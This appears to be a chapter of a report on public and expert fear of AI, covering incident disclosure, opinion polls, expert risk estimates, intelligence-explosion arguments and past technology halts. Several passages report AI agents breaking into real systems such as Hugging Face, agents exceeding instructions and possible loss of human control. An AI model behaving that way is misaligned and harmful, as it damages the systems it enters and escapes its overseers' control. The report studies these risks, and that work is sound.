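People who hear about a failure often become more afraid, so a company that wants calm customers has a reason to keep quiet. The case for disclosure is that customers can then treat a lack of news as evidence that nothing serious has happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there's a 20% chance that a company's agents have done something serious in the past three months, and that no news of it has appeared. If the company would have disclosed such an incident 90% of the time, the chance that one happened falls to about 2%. If it would have disclosed only 10% of the time, the chance is still about 18%, so its customers have learned almost nothing from the lack of news, even though they may feel just as calm.

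Cruise admitted that its report to federal regulators had left out that its car dragged a pedestrian. Anyone who had relied on the company's earlier reports then had reason to doubt that they were complete.

IIHS's chief research officer, David Zuby, predicts in a comment on Waymo's website that publishing crash and mileage data will "foster public trust". Fear among drivers surveyed by AAA fell from 68% to 61% between 2023 and 2025, which is consistent with his prediction, but Waymo was also expanding its service, and most of those drivers had probably never seen its data. So there is little evidence yet that disclosure makes people more trusting, though there is good reason to think it makes their trust better founded.

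Disclosure can also mislead people if it comes without context. In the IIHS study, companies reported 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on, but only 159 were serious enough that a reasonable person would have told the police. Before 2025, a company had to log a crash even when a car scraped its underside while turning into a car park. A careful company that reports everything can look worse than a careless one that doesn't, unless regulators make everyone report the same things. In the poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, 78% supported compulsory crash reporting, and 61% said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. But people are not always good at predicting what will reassure them. In the study by Tausch and colleagues, a certificate made no detectable difference to how much participants trusted FinBot.

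Nobody has yet settled what to divide incidents by when calculating a failure rate for AI agents. Mileage works for cars because every mile carries some chance of a crash. The 481 million records that Anthropic searched for break-ins are a poor substitute, because many of them may come from tasks in which the model had no opportunity to break into anything. Dividing four incidents by 481 million would give a reassuringly small number, but it would be a poor measure of how an agent behaves when it has the chance.

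## Surveys of the public

Most polls about AI ask whether people are concerned about it, whether it will do more harm than good, or whether it is developing too fast. They seldom ask directly whether people are afraid. The polls are most useful for finding out which dangers people have in mind, and several of the most common dangers have little to do with how a machine behaves.

### Measuring fear

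Psychologists measure these fears with questionnaires that are usually too long for national polls. Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues developed the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale in Japan. Respondents rate how far they agree with 14 statements, for example that they would feel uneasy if robots really had emotions. The scale gives separate scores for attitudes to dealing with robots, to their influence on society and to their emotions. A scale of AI anxiety by Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang separates worry about having to learn to use AI from worry about losing work to it. Researchers could use separate scores to see whether a safeguard had eased one worry but not another.

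One national survey does measure fear itself. Every year, Chapman University in California asks Americans how afraid they are of each item on a long list. Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee used an earlier edition for their 2017 study of fear of autonomous robots and AI, and found that about a quarter of Americans were afraid or very afraid.

In April 2026, the survey asked 1,221 adults about particular harms. According to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek report on the results, 51.9% were afraid or very afraid of AI harming politics, and 49.7% of AI harming the economy. Corrupt officials topped the full list of fears, as usual. AI harming politics came third and AI harming the economy seventh, both ahead of climate change, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026).

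Marketplace presents this as AI's first appearance in the top ten. But Gazzetta reports that Chapman's researchers had not asked specifically about fears of AI before, so the ranking can't show that these fears have grown. The results also can't show that fear has doubled since Liang and Lee's study, because the two surveys asked different questions. Someone who fears what AI will do to politics may be thinking of forged videos and the people who make them rather than a machine that acts on its own.

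### How wording changes the answer

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports that 73% of Americans are concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked people to rate the risk of human extinction from AI, and 33% called it high, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. These results may not conflict. Someone who thinks the risk is small can still be concerned about it, because extinction would kill everyone. The 73% also includes 35% who were "somewhat" concerned, and the 38% who were "very" concerned are close to ABC's 33%.

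Agree-or-disagree statements cause a different problem, because people can agree with both a favorable statement about AI and an unfavorable one. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it will have valuable ones. Those shares add up to 121%, so at least 21% of people must have agreed with both. A campaigner could accurately quote only the first figure, and an AI company only the second.

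In an Ipsos survey, 63% agreed with a similar statement, that products and services using AI "make me nervous" (RealClearPolling, *To AI or Not To AI?*). When YouGov (2026) let people pick any words that described their feelings about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious" (which may not mean they were afraid), 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical".

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought it was too fast, 8% too slow, and "a quarter" about right. The Associated Press's own story, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, puts the last group at 27%. "A quarter" is probably that figure rounded, since the three shares then add up to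 99%.

Other pollsters had asked earlier in the year. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Fox News did so in January. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives figures for February, and YouGov asked in May.

| Poll in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
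|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January (voters only) | 59% | 33% | 6% | – |
| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, May | 71% | 27% | 2% | – |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

These polls don't clearly show that worry grew until May and then eased. Pew reported a "not sure" group, and among people who gave an opinion, 75% said "too fast", a larger share than in any of the later polls. When YouGov asked a similar question three weeks after its May poll, fewer Democrats, independents and Republicans said "too fast", and the share who said "about right" also fell, from 27% to 22%. Both can fall only if more people gave no opinion, most likely because the wording had changed.

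### Is worry growing?

Pollsters can track changes in fear of AI only by repeating a question in the same words. Fox News found in December 2025 that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, 7 points more than two years earlier. The increase is probably too large to be due to chance.

Gallup (2026), which runs its survey with Bentley University, and the Quinnipiac University Poll both found a less steady pattern. Quinnipiac's earlier results appear in Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), and its earlier results on jobs appear in Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026).

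| Repeated question | Earlier results | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely or very worried about AI (Fox News) | 56% (2023) | 63% (December 2025) |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| AI will reduce job opportunities (Government Technology) | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
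| AI will make my own job obsolete (Government Technology) | 21% (April 2025) | 30% (March 2026) |

Americans were more negative about AI in 2026 than in 2025, but their answers to Gallup's question had only returned to the 2023 level. The biggest rise in the table is in the belief that AI will reduce job opportunities. Making machines behave ethically would not address that concern.

Quinnipiac asked about harm in daily life both before and after the summer in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real systems, and found no increase. This is only weak evidence that the incidents didn't affect public opinion, since few people would expect a break-in at Hugging Face to affect their daily lives. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), YouGov's report on a poll from the week before, suggests the opposite in its headline. It also shows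 a large difference by party, with 53% of Democrats calling the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

Using AI does not seem to calm people's fears of it much. In the Chapman survey, 46% of those who used AI at least weekly feared that it would harm politics, compared with 55% of those who never used it, but people who are afraid of AI may avoid it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of adults who had tried a major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in the latest survey. If familiarity had a strong calming effect, worry should have fallen over those months, but it rose on most of the repeated questions. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports growing concern among young adults, who tend to use AI most. About half of all Americans in that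 survey were more concerned than excited.

Fear of AI doesn't vary with age in the same way everywhere. In early November 2026, the polling firm Russian Field and the magazine Naked Science asked 1,800 Russian adults whether fears of AI slipping out of human control were justified or exaggerated. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), 18% said definitely justified and 41% probably justified, a total of 59%, which the newspaper rounds up to "over 60%". Agreement rose with age, from 49% of those under 30 to 68% of those over 60. In the AP-NORC poll, by contrast, Americans under 30 were more concerned about the speed of AI's development than those over 60. The questions differ, but young Americans' greater concern may have more to do with the American job market than with their age.

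### Which fears each answer could ease

When Quinnipiac asked Americans whether they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so, 52% chose people and 33% chose autonomous agents. Because respondents had to choose, the 33% understates how many fear autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, reports that most Americans worry about AI harming people on its own, and that even more worry about people using it to harm others.

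The table below lists the most common fears alongside machine ethics, AI safety research and halting. For jobs, human judgement and extinction, it gives the share of respondents in the ABC poll who saw a "high risk".

| Fear | How common | Machine ethics | AI safety research | Halting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents harm people on their own | 33% fear this more than misuse | Addresses it, if the principles hold in practice | Addresses it | Keeps new systems from appearing but leaves current ones running |
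| People use AI to harm others | 52% fear this more than agents | Helps when the machine refuses | Helps by blocking and detecting abuse | Limits how powerful the tools become |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% | No effect | No effect, or speeds it up | Delays it |
| People can no longer decide things without AI | 62% | Little effect, and could make it worse | Little effect | Slows it at most |
| Humanity dies out | 33% | Helps only if it works on far more capable systems | The same | Helps if every country complies |

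Machine ethics helps only partly with misuse, because people who want to do harm can choose which model they use. If one model refuses to write a virus, they can turn to another that will. The most common worry in the ABC poll was that AI will hack secure computer systems, which 73% saw as a high risk. That worry could fit either of the first two rows, since the hacker might be an AI agent exceeding its instructions or a criminal using AI.

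Success in safety research may increase the fear of losing jobs. The Associated Press spoke to Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, who imagines self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night. Those trucks could replace him only if engineers made them safe enough to be allowed on the road. Theusch also mentioned *The Terminator*, so he may fear dangerous machines as well, and the same engineering could reduce that fear while increasing his fear of losing his job.

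CBS found that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about it in other ways. Perhaps their worry about jobs causes the other pessimism, in which case retraining or income support might reassure some people more than a better stop button would. It is equally possible that these people are pessimistic in general.

### What people want done

CBS found that most Americans want to slow AI down and very few want to stop it completely. A week or so later, Quinnipiac found that 30% favoured stopping development of powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and another 47% preferred to slow it down. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) found that just under two-thirds of 2,000 adults surveyed in autumn 2025 backed an immediate pause until AI is proven safe.

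Support for a stop therefore ranges from almost nobody to nearly two-thirds, and differences between the questions explain much of this range. Stopping "completely" sounds more permanent than stopping "until" a condition is met. Quinnipiac also let respondents choose to slow down, so anyone who wanted some restraint could pick that instead of a stop.

Who pays for a poll also matters. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, commissioned its own poll. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for stricter rules, and its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) says that voters chose mandatory safety standards over every alternative it offered them. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI until a new regulator has set rules, and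 to ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that more than two-thirds agreed. But respondents had to give a single answer about both the pause and the ban, even if they liked only one of them.

The campaigners' results may still be right. Fox News, which has no stake in a pause, found that 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to rapid development meant to keep ahead of countries like China, though the word "careful" makes that option hard to reject. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. Across all these polls, large majorities want AI to develop more slowly or under stricter conditions, but the claim that most Americans want a halt depends on the questions most favourable to it.

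The public also sees safety work and a halt to development as compatible. Both the Quinnipiac option and the Future of Life Institute's would end the halt once someone had shown that AI was safe, which is a job for safety researchers. Voters polled by the AI Policy Institute thought the most powerful systems should be built only if people could shut them down and keep control of them. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same about promoting innovation.

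Many people would go further and keep the final decision for themselves. Rutgers found that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make unsupervised decisions about hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. Participants in Bigman and Gray's experiments felt much the same about surgery. Most of the public would rather not have an autonomous system make these decisions, however well it behaves.

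### Who would be believed

If researchers made AI safer, someone would have to tell the public, and most of the people who could do so aren't trusted. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3% trusted them a lot. Gallup found that 27% of Americans in 2026 trusted businesses in general at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% the year before but above the levels of 2023 and 2024.

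Public distrust of AI companies is a problem for machine ethics and safety research because the companies run most of the tests on their own models. If a company honestly reported that its new model misbehaves a quarter as often as the old one, most of the public would start out doubting the company. Some doubt is reasonable, given what the companies disclosed over the summer. But this distrust applies to good evidence as well as bad, so it will also keep people from being reassured when they should be.

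Public confidence in government isn't much higher. In the Fox News poll of January 2026, 36% were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly, compared with 39% in 2023. The 3-point drop is within the margin of error, though RealClearPolling describes it as growing doubt. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Only 31% approved of how President Trump was handling AI.

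Most people still want the government to do more about AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% thought it had done too little to regulate AI. On a similar question, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that the share who thought it wasn't doing enough rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. People can want the government to act while doubting its competence, so a new law might not reassure those who asked for it.

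In a December 2025 Fox News poll on who should oversee AI, about 61% chose a part of government, whether state governments (26%), Congress (24%) or the president (11%). The technology industry was the most common single answer, at 28%. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, companies ranked fourth among the possible decision-makers. CBS found that people want companies and the government to share the responsibility.

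Independent checks are the obvious response to this distrust, and the 86% who support independent standards seem to agree. But it is unclear whether people would believe the results, since the certificate that Tausch and colleagues tested had no detectable effect on trust.

### Would a slowdown make people less afraid?

Polls that ask whether people support an AI slowdown can't show whether one would relieve their fears. Some people may have little fear of AI but support a slowdown because they consider it sensible policy or want time to retrain. Others may be terrified of AI but oppose a slowdown because they fear China even more.

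The CBS poll suggests that many Americans want to slow AI down, but most also think the United States has to develop it faster than China does. The United States could do both only if China slowed down too. If the United States slowed down alone, some people might worry less about rogue machines but more about Chinese AI. Polling people only about rogue machines would then make the slowdown look like a success.

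News of a slowdown might also alarm some people, as news of precautions against phone masts sometimes did. But the effect might well be small, because 73% are already concerned about human survival and so few people would be hearing of the danger for the first time.

To find out whether a slowdown reduces fear, a pollster would have to ask the same people the same question about their fear before and after one, and compare them with people elsewhere whose AI industry carried on as before. Even a clear fall in fear would not show whether people were right to be less afraid. The third of Americans who see a high risk of extinction, and the Russians who think fears of losing control are justified, were giving opinions on a technical question that most of them cannot investigate.

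## Surveys and statements of experts

The people who know AI safety research best mostly do not find it reassuring. If they did, others would have good reason to worry less, because AI researchers are better placed than the public to judge how dangerous autonomous intelligent systems are. Many AI researchers think the danger is small, but safety research seems to have little to do with their view, and safety specialists tend to be more worried than their colleagues.

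### What AI researchers expect

Since 2016, Katja Grace and her colleagues at the research project AI Impacts have surveyed people who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round. It came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, long before the attack on Hugging Face.

According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey results, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and about 10% of recipients replied. In one question, AI Impacts asked for the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The average answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%. Across this question and two close variants, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26%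 gave at least 25%.

The median had doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10%, while the average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The doubling exaggerates the change, because people answer such questions in round numbers and the median can jump when only a few of them change their minds.

These figures also include outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that an earlier prediction tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%.

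In the 2024 survey, 72% of researchers wanted more safety research. When asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Most apparently don't think the risk calls for a slowdown.

Extinction isn't their most common worry either. 83% of respondents thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. As Portfolio points out, the 3% figure doesn't contradict the other results, because someone can take an extreme risk seriously and still worry more about something else.

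### Who answers, and how much the answers are worth

Nine in ten of the researchers invited in 2024 didn't reply, and those who did may have been unusually worried. In the most extreme case, everyone who didn't reply would have given less than 10%, and the 51% would amount to about 760 people, or just under 4% of everyone invited.

Safety campaigners are very unlikely to account for the 2023 survey's headline median of 5%. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace explains that the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and that AI Impacts paid participants. Only about 10% of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines particularly interested them. Those who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5%.

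For comparison, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience of an event at Harvard gave an average answer of 50.5% to nearly the same question before the event. The most likely reason for much of the gap is that people worried about AI chose to attend, but the slightly different wording and advances in AI between the two surveys may also have contributed.

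The AI Impacts survey probably underrepresents employees of the companies with the most advanced systems, who know those systems best. AI Impacts found the researchers it surveyed through published papers, and these companies publish less than they used to.

It's also unclear whether anyone can estimate such a risk. Respondents to the 2024 survey gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. These milestones are nearly the same, yet the dates are 56 years apart. Answers that depend this much on wording can't distinguish a 5% risk from a 10% one. Grace herself sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. She values them because they disprove the assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried. If that assumption were true, the public would have a strong reason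 to be calm.

### Does knowing the safety work make experts calmer?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Participants rated how well they knew several ideas from safety research, including instrumental convergence (the tendency of systems with different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation) and scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than people).

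Many respondents were unfamiliar with AI safety concepts. For example, 63% had at most heard of the term "instrumental convergence". Those who knew more about these concepts were less relaxed about AI risk. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

The average answers also differed by occupation, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

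| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Human-level AI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The first column needs a lot of caution. Every average in it is a whole number of sevenths, so the column probably represents seven people. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the survey.

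Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research, but the evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one explains only about 5% of the variation in the other. In AI Impacts' survey, the researchers who had barely thought about the subject weren't noticeably less worried than the rest.

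Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that learning about safety research makes people worry, since people often go into the field because they're already worried. Instrumental convergence is also a reason to expect trouble, so knowing about it could hardly reassure anyone. A fairer test would be whether experts who know how well the current safeguards work are calmer than those who don't.

In a small experiment, Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts and asked for their opinions before and afterwards. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the engineer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, meant as a neutral baseline, was a magazine article about a new technique for blocking malicious uses of AI. Opinions hardly changed whichever text people read, with no clear sign that the warnings alarmed them or that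 the article about a safeguard reassured them. But only 87 people completed the experiment, about 22 per text, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### How much experts expect safeguards to help

Asking experts for two estimates of risk, one with safeguards and one without, is a more direct way to find out whether safeguards reassure them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts for both estimates for 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. The experts used the Delphi method, giving estimates anonymously, reading one another's reasoning and revising their answers, over three rounds in late 2025.

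The experts put the probability of a catastrophe above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if current trends continued. With reasonable, cost-effective precautions, they put it above 10% for only five, but still above 5% for all 24.

Experts on this panel think precautions would help a great deal but still leave a risk that most industries would never accept. The threshold for a "catastrophe" is fairly low, however. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) defines it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. The researchers also warn against adding the probabilities together, because the categories overlap.

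The five risks that persisted despite precautions were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. Safety research could plausibly reduce the first two further, but the others depend mostly on how people use machines that work as intended. By contrast, the risk of an arms race between developers fell from 16.6% to below 10% with precautions, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*. The lower figure seems optimistic because rivals would have to agree to stop racing.

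### Experts and the public on the same questions

Experts are more optimistic than the public about AI overall. In a 2025 Pew survey described by Portfolio, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults.

The public expects a worse result from AI than experts do, even though it expects slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2037. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, said 2028.

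Experts may be more hopeful because they understand the benefits better, because people who like AI go to work on it, or because it pays them well. A survey can't separate these explanations.

Experts can also be both hopeful and fearful about AI. In the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, 68% of researchers thought that machines better than people at every task were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The same person could therefore tell Pew that AI will be good for the country and tell AI Impacts that it might cause human extinction, without contradiction.

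### Warnings from the people who build the systems

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, supported the warning and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). But he said that "the risk from present models is low", as Common Dreams reports. His fear is about future systems, so good test results for today's Claude models don't remove it.

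Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano, who helped invent debate, a safety method that pits AI systems against each other, do not seem reassured. Irving puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

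Irving's estimate comes from interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research conducted with 12 current and former employees of AI companies. Palisade admits that the group isn't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, and those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

Employees whose wealth depends on an AI company also have a reason to play down the danger, though warning that the product is powerful enough to end the world may impress investors. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade that people should be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Safety researchers would find it harder to get funding if everyone thought AI was safe. These interests don't make their estimates wrong. Coxon gave up his job to give his warning, which is good evidence that he believes it but not that he's right.

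### Could AI progress outrun the safety work?

In *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues (2026) give a reason why safety research that works today might not be enough later. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The company employees signed in a personal capacity, according to the Greek site InfoCom.

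Only a few thousand people now work on the most advanced AI. If AI systems could do that work, companies could run many copies at once and add the equivalent of millions of researchers. Those AI researchers would build even better ones. Years of progress might then happen in months, with little or no human oversight. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its systems did 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

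Whether this becomes an explosion depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one round of improvement takes 12 months and each round doubles the speed of research. If each new round needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the next two take 9 months and just under 7. If each new round needs three times as much work, the next two take 18 months and 27, so progress slows even though the researchers keep getting faster.

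Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Chan and colleagues think preliminary evidence suggests that the loop could overcome such obstacles, but they accept that limited hardware, tasks that are hard to automate and diminishing returns might prevent an explosion. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that some systems already improve their own ability to make further improvements, but that this doesn't demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

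Chan and colleagues support both safety research and restraint. They want governments to place auditors inside AI companies, set safety requirements, and prepare to limit how fast new capabilities are developed and to shut down dangerous experiments. If they are right about the pace of AI progress, safety researchers could still be testing one generation of systems when the next is already in use.

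### The case for less concern

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't take part in that paper, as HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes. He considers the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe effectively zero. He has long argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that language models won't reach human-level intelligence however large they get. He thinks human-level AI will require new designs, and that engineers can build safeguards into them as they go.

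Many less famous researchers share parts of this view. Some of Field's participants wrote that language models have no motives of their own, or that it's naive to extrapolate from a graph. In an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, 52.4% thought human-level AI would need a fundamental breakthrough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

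LeCun's point about domination is similar to Bryson and Kime's and has the same limit, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face did harm without appearing to seek power. His claim about language models is more important, because safety researchers will have much more time if progress stalls without a breakthrough. But his calm depends on a forecast about the technology and on trust in future engineering, and doesn't require any existing safety method to work.

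The Cybernews survey is small, but it's more recent than the others. About 64% of its participants found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), apparently about the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development. These results can't show whether the summer's incidents changed researchers' minds, because Cybernews hadn't asked them before.

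*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists well-known figures' estimates of the existential risk from AI, which range from zero (LeCun) to about 50% (Hinton) to almost 100% (Yampolskiy). These people have access to much the same published evidence, so most of them must be badly wrong. Quoting only one of them can make experts as a group seem either unconcerned or terrified.

### A probability is not a feeling

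None of these surveys measured how afraid experts are. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi found it contradictory that many researchers in the 2023 survey put the probability of extinction at 10% or more without reporting extreme concern. This may be inconsistent, but it isn't unusual, since people who know that smoking could kill them often smoke without much worry.

Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports Coxon's claim that executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. Nobody can check private conversations, but if he's right, public statements make experts look calmer than they are.

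Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, told Palisade that the chance of extinction is at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. He also said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. He evidently thinks safety research is worth doing but hasn't made the world safe.

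## Halts and slowdowns that have been tried

People have halted new technologies before, and in 2026 AI companies halted some of their own work. These cases are good evidence about how long a halt lasts and what ends it, but much weaker evidence about its effect on fear, because hardly anyone measured fear before and after.

### Three earlier halts

In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from cancer-causing viruses. Scientists generally complied. In February 1975, about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health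 turned the agreement into formal rules in 1976.

No pollster seems to have tracked public worry over those years, but some people became more concerned after the halt. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months, until a board of residents recommended allowing them with extra safeguards. One complaint was that scientists had been making the rules for themselves. From 1978 the NIH relaxed its rules, as research suggested the danger was smaller than Berg and his colleagues had feared. Scientists had good reason to worry less, but most of it came from work done after the halt.

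The European Union's halt on new genetically modified crops lasted much longer. The EU stopped approving them after 1998, and in 1999 several governments said they would block approvals until there were rules for labelling modified food and tracing it from farm to shop. Those rules took effect in April 2004. A month later, the European Commission approved a type of modified sweet maize, although national ministers had failed to agree on it.

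In the EU's Eurobarometer polls, support for genetically modified food fell between 1996 and 1999, changed little by 2002 and didn't recover after approvals resumed. By 2010, opponents outnumbered supporters by nearly three to one. A halt of almost six years, followed by stricter rules, didn't make most Europeans comfortable with the food. Support might have fallen further without the halt, though, and crops approved earlier stayed on the market throughout.

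At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The authority objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on people's data and didn't check users' ages. In April it published a list of conditions, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after meeting enough of them. Nobody seems to have measured whether Italians felt better about ChatGPT afterwards. If they did, they were probably reassured about privacy and children, because the conditions had little to do with what a more capable system might do on its own.

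### From an open letter to actual pauses

About a week before the Italian order, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter in which it asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It wanted all the main developers to take part and outsiders to be able to verify the pause. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no major laboratory paused training.

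The employees' letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", asked for less, without calling for a halt, but had more support inside the companies. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signatories. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the signatories wanted the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. OpenAI endorsed the idea, saying in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

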